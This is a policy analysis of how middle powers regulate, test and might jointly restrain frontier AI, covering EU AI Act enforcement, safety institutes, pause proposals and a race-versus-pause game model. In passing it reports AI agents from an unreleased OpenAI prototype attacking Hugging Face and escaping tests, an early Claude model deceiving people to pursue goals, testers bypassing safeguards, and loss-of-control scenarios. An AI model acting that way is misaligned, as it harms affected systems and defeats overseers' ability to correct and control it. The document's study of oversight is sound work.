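The mapping by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed record of what these states require. It covers the European Union and nineteen states, including Canada, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers collected laws, guidance, strategies and bills, accepted only the original texts, and asked outside experts to check the findings for each jurisdiction. They split 101 documents into 382 provisions and noted whom each addresses and its legal force. They also recorded 205 cases in which a completed search found nothing. Anthropic's Claude helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each of these against the source.

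The study follows a model from development to accident through four areas of governance:

- Systemic risk assessment, in which somebody must look for dangers that could disrupt a whole sector or cause serious harm.
- Evaluation and verification, in which somebody must measure what a model does or check claims about it.
- Prohibitions, together with any arrangements for noticing a breach.
- Reporting of serious incidents.

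Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. The study's conclusion gives the figure as fifteen, seemingly because it leaves out Germany, which reaches three only with the help of EU law. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are binding. The EU and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none. Provisions on evaluation are weaker still, since only six of the 136 are binding and 90 let organisations assess themselves.

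According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. But the study's chapter on testing counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a duty. The summary is more accurate, because Article 30 only requires companies to make an effort to have high-impact systems certified in advance, which is much weaker than requiring them to test a frontier model. South Korea does, however, require developers above its compute threshold to assess and reduce risks.

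| Jurisdiction | Binding duty on frontier developers | Main approach to testing | Serious-incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, including the Netherlands | Test models, reduce systemic risks | Developers test, and the EU's AI Office can run its own evaluations | Developers report to the AI Office |
| South Korea | Assess and manage risks | Developers report their risk management to the ministry | Voluntary guidance for financial companies |
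| Canada | None | A government institute tests by agreement | None |
| Singapore | None | The government publishes test methods and has promised to test frontier models itself | Recommended above a threshold that nobody has set |
| UAE | None | The central bank and a financial free zone supervise firms they already regulate | None |

Few provisions in the sample address loss of control. Only four call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system, three from the Australian state of New South Wales and one from India. Nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions against loss of control come from the UAE, including ethics guidance against AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. That is more than the UAE's signature on the Bletchley Declaration would suggest, but the country's only binding provisions in the study concern data protection in Dubai's financial free zone.

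The EU does well in the study partly because Schwab and colleagues built their categories largely from EU and other international texts. They also recorded the contents of documents rather than what companies do, so the study would miss a case where an official persuaded a developer by telephone to delay a launch.

### The Netherlands and the AI Office

The Netherlands is not in the sample, but the EU's AI Act applies there as it does in France and Germany, which are. The Act applies to companies directly, without a national law to carry it out. Neither France nor Germany has binding national rules for general-purpose models.

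The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the South Korean and Californian thresholds, though a developer may try to show that its model is an exception. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, so many of them probably fall under the European rules but not South Korea's. Mistral's latest model, at an estimated 2 × 10^25, would also exceed the European threshold.

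The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules, so Dutch ministers cannot use them to fine OpenAI. The Netherlands has one of 27 seats on the board where member states coordinate. In exchange for having only a small say, the Dutch government gains the leverage of the whole European market, which is much harder for a developer to abandon than the Dutch market alone.

In August, two Dutch members of parliament asked whether the government would press for a duty to report AI systems that escape from tests. The EU's AI Act already imposes part of such a duty. Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" or face fines. But the Act sets no deadline in days, and no binding rule in any of the twenty jurisdictions covers near misses. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business report on the EU's new enforcement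 powers, quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, as complaining that the EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post.

### Whether European rules travel

The Brussels effect is lawyers' name for a company adopting a European rule worldwide because running two systems would cost more than running one. The standard example is the EU's data-protection law of 2018. Firms had to rebuild the way they stored data and recorded consent, and after that they had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries.

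Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI rules will spread in the same way. Christoph, one of the researchers they cite, argues that compliance is divisible, because a developer can keep the trained model, which is the expensive part, identical everywhere and vary the paperwork. European customers would get full risk assessments, while everyone else would get the legal minimum. Iradukunda had argued in 2025 that the rules would spread, because the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Tailoring a model to each market costs so much that the Code would become the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

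The two are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules may eventually require changes to the model. The outcome probably depends on the kind of safeguard, and European rules may spread more readily where they concern alignment than where they concern misuse. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different filters for different customers, and a company can vary filters by country in the same way. But a company that trains a model to accept correction has little reason to train a second, less correctable one for Singapore.

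A developer can limit the effect in other ways. The Code commits a company not to proceed when the risk of loss of control is too high, and a company might try to meet that commitment by keeping the model out of Europe. Anthropic has already withheld Mythos 5.1 from institutions outside the United States for other reasons. The Code also binds only its signatories. Other companies must meet the Act's duties another way, and the EU has removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for everyone.

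### Enforcement since August

The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents and order a company to correct faults.

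The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman took a harder tone, reminding developers that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

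In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. A further round of questions followed in November. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that they covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

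Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission responded that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, because the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October. Officials could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly, but legal experts doubt that the law extends that far. The Commission would have a stronger case against OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had scheduled for general release on 9 July, in the week of the attack. But an unreleased prototype was responsible for most of the agents' activity,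 and the whole episode took place before the Office had its powers.

The law has so far produced answers that no single middle power could have compelled, but nobody has shown publicly that it has changed a model. The Office may also struggle to check what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society organisations and several researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much compute a company used.

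### What an institute can obtain

A safety institute can download an open-weight model or buy access to a commercial one, as any customer can. It needs the developer's agreement to study a model before release or with its filters off.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets more access to developers' models than most such institutes. The British government founded it in 2023 with £100 million. AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and published an evaluation in April, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Singapore's officials had to rely on published evaluations. Money helps because it pays for specialists whose findings developers want to hear. But Britain also has Google DeepMind and close intelligence ties with the United States, which a Dutch or Singaporean institute with the same budget would lack.

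Even AISI has no legal power to make companies submit models, change them or delay a launch. In November, Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute. Independent testing organisations complain that their access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. The United States also relies on voluntary cooperation, though it can fall back on export controls if a company refuses. An executive order in June asked developers to let federal agencies test models for 30 days before release, and Chatham House notes reports that companies had lobbied against a longer period.

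Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a body with a mandate to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. The institutes in Canada, Singapore and South Korea can publish or advise. A parliament could change this without more scientists by leaving the testing where it is and giving an existing regulator the power to suspend sales when the testers report a serious fault.

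### Faults that outside testers found

Developers have changed their products in response to outside tests, even without a legal threat. In September 2025, OpenAI described how AISI had spent months attacking the safeguards meant to keep ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. The testers submitted more than a dozen reports, which led OpenAI to change its systems. An American government team had found flaws that could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in a session, and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

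Anthropic gave a similar account that month. It said the British and American testers had found a general way around early versions of its filters, and that it redesigned that part of its safeguards because a simple patch would not have been enough.

British officials achieved these real effects by being useful, but the effects mostly concern misuse. The repairs were to protections around the model, and a filter that blocks questions about viruses, for example, does not make an agent more willing to shut down.

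The closest case on alignment involves a private organisation, Apollo Research in London. In May 2025, it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because the model deceived people too readily in pursuit of its goals. Anthropic reduced the problem in a later version, which it released. But the company had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and attributed it to a fault it was already correcting, so Apollo's advice may not have affected the outcome.

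### A network that shares methods

In November 2024, institutes and offices from ten governments formed a network to develop common tests. Canada, Singapore, South Korea and the EU were founding members, alongside Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Australia and Kenya. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. No Gulf state was a founder, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU.

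The members' first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. Singapore and Japan led the second, which tested two models in ten languages to see whether safeguards that work in English also work in languages such as Malay and Kiswahili. The third tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity.

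The exercises were mainly about testing methods. If two institutes run the same test and get different results, they need to find out why before either can confront a developer with a finding. Smaller members gain the most, since they can reuse tests they lack the resources to design. But the models in the first two exercises had open weights, so the institutes could test them without permission. The network gives members no right to see an unreleased American model. Chatham House describes the network as "not designed for political action" and wants members to use it to share warnings and respond to crises.

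Research reaches developers more easily than testing does, because a company can adopt a published method without admitting a fault or revealing a secret. In July 2025, AISI opened a £15 million fund for alignment research, with Canada's institute and Anthropic among its partners. A developer that supports such work will at least see the results. Research can also reach developers through a regulator, since the testing organisation METR has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of loss of control. But nobody has to use what the researchers produce, a weakness that also limits the Singapore Consensus.

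### Leicht's case for working on deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that advanced AI is dangerous. But he criticizes safety advocates for treating middle powers as a way to influence Washington and Beijing, when the advocates could be helping middle powers cope with AI after it arrives.

He argues first that regulation does not give Europe leverage over American AI developers. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's Code well made, but expects that a developer who finds a rule too burdensome will ask the American government to intervene, and that Europe will back down for fear of retaliation. He thinks foreign regulation of technology succeeds when officials negotiate it quietly before politicians notice, as happened with data protection. AI is now too prominent for that, and he doubts that even a Democratic administration would invite Europeans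 to regulate American AI companies.

Leicht, who does not rely on the argument about paperwork, thinks developers could hardly build a separate product for Europe, so a condition on sales there is in effect a rule about development. He agrees on this technical point with those who expect the Code to spread, but doubts whether Europe would dare to enforce it.

Second, he claims that the attempt does harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety proposals as European imports. At home, when advocates ask a government to use its scarce influence for the whole world's benefit, ministers worried about jobs and defence stop listening. Some advocates have also been reluctant to support European data centres and models for fear of adding another competitor to the race, which makes them look indifferent to their own country's interests.

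Leicht would move the money and people to problems that a middle power can solve by itself. Its citizens are rich targets for criminals with AI, and since its government cannot regulate the models at their source, it has good reason to pay for defences. It also needs a plan for what happens if income moves from local workers to American companies it cannot easily tax. Sound national strategies also make the world more stable, because a country that believes it is falling behind might start a conflict or try to halt AI development by cutting off chip supplies. Leicht concedes that if such work made middle powers strong, they might one day influence AI development after all.

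Much of this is persuasive. The Dutch hospital will benefit from a continuity plan, and the Singaporean bank from faster patching, whatever OpenAI does. His point about credibility also has some merit, though he offers little evidence of how many officials have stopped listening.

The best reply comes from Schwab and colleagues, who argue that middle powers have already done most of what he recommends. These countries' rules overwhelmingly concern the organisations that buy, install and use AI. They have neglected the small further step of attaching consequences to test results, which a country can do without a treaty or a threat to Washington.

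The July incidents strengthen the reply. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had deployed the prototype, so no rule about deployment would have applied to it. Better defences would have helped Hugging Face, as Leicht would say, but they would not have helped other governments learn what had happened inside OpenAI. Most of his objections don't apply to cooperative testing. AISI did not coerce OpenAI into repairing its safeguards, and a government that knows how a model fails can better protect its own hospitals.

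A country with only a handful of experts should therefore follow his advice and put most of them to work on deployment. But his advice is a weaker reason to give up testing, which serves both purposes, or to abandon the European rules just as officials are first trying to use them.

### What would decide it

The Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic will test Leicht's prediction about enforcement. He will have been wrong if the Commission orders a change to how the companies contain or train models and they comply despite American objections, and right if it settles for longer documents or drops the matter after a threat of tariffs. A court ruling that the research exemption covers escaped test models would be weaker evidence, since legislators could amend the Act.

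Institutes in the network could also test cheaply whether European rules affect the safeguards developers use elsewhere. Testers in Rotterdam and Singapore could buy access to the same model on the same day and send it the same few thousand requests. Different answers would show that the developer varies its safeguards by market. Identical answers would be harder to interpret, because the developer might have chosen the safeguards for its own reasons. Only its internal records could show whether European law was the cause.

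AISI or the developers could supply the missing evidence on testing by publishing, for each model tested before release, the faults that testers reported, what the company changed and whether the launch date moved. A few cases in which a company retrained a model because outsiders had found that it resisted correction would strengthen the case for institutes more than more joint exercises would.

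## Whether a coalition of middle powers could restrain frontier development

Testers and regulators can find faults in a finished model, but no middle power has stopped a developer from training the next one. Several researchers want middle powers to act together, either to delay superintelligence or to set conditions on how companies build it. A coalition would probably be better at helping the United States and China keep to a pause they already wanted than at forcing one on them. Its members might also have to give up American AI services and their own national models, both of which their current strategies try to secure.

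### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and doubt that developers will solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Their draft has four main rules:

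- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- States ban research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.
- People may go on using existing models.

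The United States and China would lead the agreement because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, another country would reach the frontier in perhaps two years. Other states would therefore have to join. The two leaders would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that refused. MIRI's *Summary* says that if everything else failed, the agreement would recognise a right to narrow cyber or military operations against facilities building superintelligence.

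Under the agreement, France and South Korea would have to abandon major AI work. The latest model from France's Mistral probably took about twenty times the permitted training compute, and the chips that South Korea lends each of its national teams could perform sixteen times the permitted amount in half a year. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that runs the agreement, though Scher and colleagues expect it to admit states with particular leverage over AI. The Netherlands and South Korea could claim seats on that basis.

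Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. A milder plan followed in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a deal among all major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that reaching superintelligence takes perhaps a decade instead of a year.

### A coalition that starts without them

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that middle powers sign an agreement before the superpowers do, then press them to join. The alternative, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to side with one superpower and hope that the superpower respects its ally's independence after winning. The ally would also rely on the superpower to keep control of the AI.

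The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world output and 20 per cent of world population. Members would then stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. Penalties would rise in fixed steps, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would act at once, so that no country faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, they could treat dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

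On rough 2025 figures, the European Union, Canada, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together have a little under a quarter of world output but only about 7 per cent of the world's population. Adding India would close the population gap. Without India, the coalition would need several other very populous countries, most of which supply little that frontier developers need.

Restricting imported AI services would be more awkward, because they come overwhelmingly from the United States and China today. Members would be cutting themselves off from the models they lost access to for nineteen days in June 2026. A government that mainly fears loss of control might accept this. But the Dutch cabinet and President Lee in Seoul mainly fear being cut off, so to them the restriction would look much like the outcome they want to avoid.

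The proposal also depends on early action. If a superpower thought superintelligence was close, it might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. By the proposal's own account, even economic isolation might then fail. That would leave only force, and it is hard to imagine Canada or Singapore using it against a nuclear power.

### Forethought's plan to bind the winner

An essay by the research organisation Forethought assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that middle powers should avoid being crushed by it. Under its plan, middle powers would first keep as much economic and military power as they could while AI advanced. They would then use that power to demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to help the United States or China take away other countries' power.

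In the first stage, middle powers would help the United States stay ahead of China in exchange for access to its best models. The essay recommends building data centres for American developers, buying shares in those companies, adopting AI widely and supporting American foreign policy. To make the bargain credible, middle powers would need to be ready to turn to China if Washington refused access, and ultimately to sell China chips and chipmaking equipment. Later they might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise.

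Most of the first stage would speed up frontier development by giving developers more sites, money and customers. The essay includes a demand for a pause, but it expects that the United States might refuse and that someone would eventually build superintelligence anyway. Its main purpose is to share power more evenly. Some of its advice also suits Britain better than the five states compared here. For example, it recommends keeping a nuclear force that could survive a first strike, but none of the five has nuclear weapons.

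The optimistic argument for the second stage is that the United States would give up little. It could still become as rich as it liked, and it would gain the cooperation of countries that no longer feared conquest. The essay also makes the pessimistic argument that the promise would bind only if no American government could undo it by retraining the AI, switching it off or building a stronger one. Washington would therefore have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently. Inspecting a training run would not show outsiders whether the transfer was permanent, because they would need to know who would win a struggle between the AI and the people trying to remove it.

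A superintelligence that nobody can correct also comes close to the definition of loss of control. The design assumes that engineers can make a model reliably refuse certain orders, but the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute say no known method can do this. The essay's smaller requests are more practical. Middle powers could ask to see the written rules for AI that the American government uses, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

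### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a political agreement at the G20, the forum of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" for this Manchester Compact:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
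3. Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first guardrail concerns alignment and loss of control, and the last is partly about misuse. None of the guardrails sets a point at which a developer should stop. The Compact would therefore place conditions on frontier development without necessarily slowing it.

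Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did when Britain last chaired the G20, after the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Greek news site Enikos's summary of Politico's reporting. He begins with technical standards, which the AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) puts the Manchester summit in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law. Burnham will therefore be asking other countries for rules that British law does not yet contain.

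The G20 works by consensus, which gives Washington a veto. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The Compact could survive that objection because existing institutes could do the checking, but they would need access that developers can now refuse.

The forum also excludes some states that might help. Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are members, but Singapore and the UAE can take part only as guests, and the Netherlands only as a guest or through the EU. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) added that guardrails against loss of control need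 the support of the United States and China. Burnham could pursue both aims by first agreeing terms with willing states and leaving the agreement open for the two superpowers to join.

### When a pause serves both rivals

Many critics think a pause would fail no matter what middle powers did, because each superpower would gain by racing while the other waited. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

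The model has two states, and each decides once whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, its superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses removes this risk but moves more slowly. "Pause" here means a temporary halt for safety, so someone still builds superintelligence eventually.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 if winning brings no advantage to 1 if the winner takes everything. Loss of control costs both states *C*, which can be more than 1 because human extinction would be worse than any victory is good. A state's expected payoff is:

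P(win) × [s − (1 − s)*C*] + P(lose) × [r(1 − *W*) − (1 − r)*C*]

Here s is the chance that the state would keep control of its own superintelligence, and r is the chance that its rival would keep control of its own. Each chance is 0.85 if that state races and 1 if it pauses.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. When the model's measure of technological uncertainty is at its lower setting of 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. If loss of control is as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 1), racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. The table gives one state's payoff in each case.

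| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| This state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

When *C* is 1, racing is the better choice for each state whatever its rival does, and both end up with 0.28 when they could have had 0.50. The critics are right about this case. When *C* is 3, each state does best by pausing if its rival pauses and racing if its rival races, so a moratorium can last if each side trusts the other. The change from the first case to the second comes at *C* = 1.59. A state would pause even while its rival raced only if *C* were above 8.86.

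The two states' interests diverge when one has a lead. If the leading state would win 73 per cent of the time when both made the same choice, it prefers a joint pause once *C* passes 0.39, but the trailing state prefers one only once *C* passes 2.79. The trailing state is harder to persuade because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed danger. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, two equal rivals would need a *C* of 2.93 before a joint pause could hold. The cost that leaders perceive also matters, and Roussel and colleagues believe it is rising. They cite opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the spread of safety institutes. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked one of their examples, an American executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Two of the researchers work at the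 Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though readers can check the algebra themselves. More recent evidence comes from the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (September 2026), which reports that worries about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

### What a country with no lab could change

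Roussel and colleagues include no third country, but the model shows where one could matter.

A coalition could punish racing. When *C* is 1, racing alone beats a joint pause by 0.07, so a penalty worth 8 per cent of a safe win would make the pause hold. Getting a state to pause while its rival raced would take a penalty of 22 per cent. If Washington valued a safe win at one year of American output, roughly $30 trillion, the 8 per cent penalty would be $2.4 trillion, about the value of a year of American goods exports.

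The penalty must also fall on both rivals. If only the United States faced it, China would still gain by racing alone, and the United States would then do better to race too. Both would race, and the United States would be poorer. This is a serious weakness in any threat to withhold ASML's most advanced machines. China already cannot buy them, so withholding them would mainly hurt the companies that supply American developers.

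Verification looks more promising. When *C* is 3, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48 per cent likely to do the same. When *C* is 2, the threshold rises to 79 per cent. Inspections by a country that both sides trust could raise a government's confidence above the threshold without coercion.

Middle powers have much of what inspectors would need. ASML's records of where its machines are and Korean memory makers' records of who buys their chips would help show how many new AI processors the world produces. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judges that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Gulf governments could admit inspectors to the data centres they host, and the Netherlands has hosted the world's chemical-weapons inspectorate for decades. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to rely heavily on their own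 intelligence, but outside inspectors could settle a dispute between them.

A coalition might also reduce the loser's potential losses. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a joint pause drops from 1.59 to 0.81, and a pause can hold at *C* = 1 without a penalty. Forethought's demand for an AI that refuses to dominate other countries could have this effect if it protected the rival superpower as well as allies. Both superpowers would have to believe that the AI would refuse, which again requires verification.

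### What military AI shows about such coalitions

The Netherlands and South Korea have already led an international effort on AI together. In 2023 they began a series of summits on the responsible use of military AI, and Spain hosted the third.

| Summit | States that endorsed the outcome | Main absences |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited |
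| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60, including the United States | China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | United States and China |

None of the summit texts was binding, yet support fell as they became more detailed, and the countries with the most powerful armed forces were the first to stop supporting them. Royal Australian Air Force guidance on the subject describes middle powers as facing a strategic choice now that the United States and China are less engaged. The summits show that two middle powers can start and sustain a discussion, but there is little sign that they can hold a superpower to its outcome.

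The United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly but may end in a treaty. They began in 2014 and work by consensus, so the United States, Russia or China alone can block a text. Governments did not give a group of experts a mandate to formulate elements of an agreement until 2023, and they left open whether it would be legally binding. Patient diplomacy has kept the main military powers in the talks, but reaching that mandate took nine years, a period in which several generations of frontier models could appear.

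Canada's campaign against landmines is the most encouraging precedent. In December 1997, 122 states signed a ban in Ottawa without the United States, Russia or China. Many of the signatories had landmines to give up, so the treaty removed weapons even without the largest powers. But middle powers have no frontier models, so a treaty on superintelligence that only they signed would restrain almost nobody who could build it.

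### Divided members and American protection

The states compared here could each contribute something useful, but they would not run the same risks.

| State | Possible contribution | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Records of chipmaking machines, a voice in EU decisions | American parts and markets for ASML |
| Canada | Safety researchers and diplomatic experience | Access to its largest export market |
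| Singapore | Contacts with Chinese and American scientists | Its position as a base for both countries' companies |
| South Korea | Records of memory sales | Its frontier project and American military support |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Data centres open to inspection | American chips, tenants and protection from Iran |

Washington could exploit these differences by offering one member a better deal than the others. Many middle powers already align themselves with the United States. Brookings counts 24 signatories of the American-led Pax Silica alliance and calls alignment with Washington the default where middle powers have built no framework of their own. The EU joined in June 2026 only after France dropped its opposition.

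Supporters can reply that the members don't need identical interests if they choose a modest task. An agreement to share records of chip sales, or to train inspectors, would be much less provocative than an embargo and would help the United States check on China. South Korea could join without needing American troops to protect it from the consequences. If the coalition threatened sanctions, it would need heavy penalties for members that left. It would also need governments that believed the danger was worse than a quarrel with Washington, and few strategies written so far suggest that they do.

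Free riding is a separate difficulty, because every country would be safer if superintelligence arrived later, including those that contributed nothing. South Korea might lose memory chip sales while Singapore enjoyed the same protection. To discourage free riding, the middle-power proposal would restrict trade with outsiders, who would lose more as the coalition grew. This could work for a large coalition, but the first members would cut themselves off from most of the world's AI market. A better start would be for members to share the costs by compensating suppliers for lost exports, much as allies divide the cost of a common defence.

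### How much time a coalition has

Barnett warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability, partly because training methods are improving. He cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the sixfold rate that Epoch AI found, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit set by Scher and colleagues in about two and a half years. At sixtyfold, it would take just over one year. This is why Scher and colleagues' agreement restricts research as well as computing, although secret research is much harder for inspectors to find than a data centre.

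Training a dangerous model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Its developer also could not prove to a rival that every copy had been deleted. Barnett therefore thinks restraint has to begin before training.

Middle powers may themselves be making frontier development harder to restrain. When a government builds sovereign computing centres or stockpiles chips in case the United States cuts off supply again, it spreads chips among more owners, which Barnett lists as one way to lose control of the hardware. A few large, registered centres would add little to this problem. Governments could keep restraint possible by recording every large purchase now and designing new centres so that inspectors could monitor them later. These measures would cost little compared with the buildings.

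Slow diplomacy is less of a handicap if a crisis makes leaders willing to act. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes coordination as close to impossible at present, because the United States and China put national advantage first, and advises states to prepare for the aftermath of an AI crisis. Middle powers could draft inspection rules and agree on who would pay for inspections before a crisis occurs. This might save critical months, though it would be useless if the crisis were the arrival of a system that nobody could stop.

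### Tests before the Manchester summit

Statements from Washington and Beijing would show which kind of coalition could help. If either government said publicly that it would pause once it could verify that the other had paused, inspectors would be more valuable than sanctions. If both said they would race regardless, only penalties large enough to change their minds would matter, and the middle powers compared here could hardly impose those without India and most of Europe.

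What states do after Manchester will be better evidence of whether a coalition can restrain frontier development than the wording they agree there. A promise of independent checks would matter a good deal if an American developer then delayed a model because the checkers found a fault. If the United States blocks the text, Britain could still bring together the states that support it. What each of them agreed to pay, disclose or stop selling would soon show whether they were serious.

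Middle powers could test ways to verify a pause in frontier AI development without waiting for the United States or China. South Korea could hide a forbidden training run among permitted work in one of its data centres and invite Dutch and Singaporean inspectors to find it, using only the access that the two superpowers might plausibly grant. The three countries would need to repeat the exercise with a team trying hard to deceive the inspectors. If the inspectors usually failed, a pause would depend on trust that the superpowers do not have in each other. If they usually found the hidden run, the coalition could offer both governments a tested means of verification that neither could easily get from the other.
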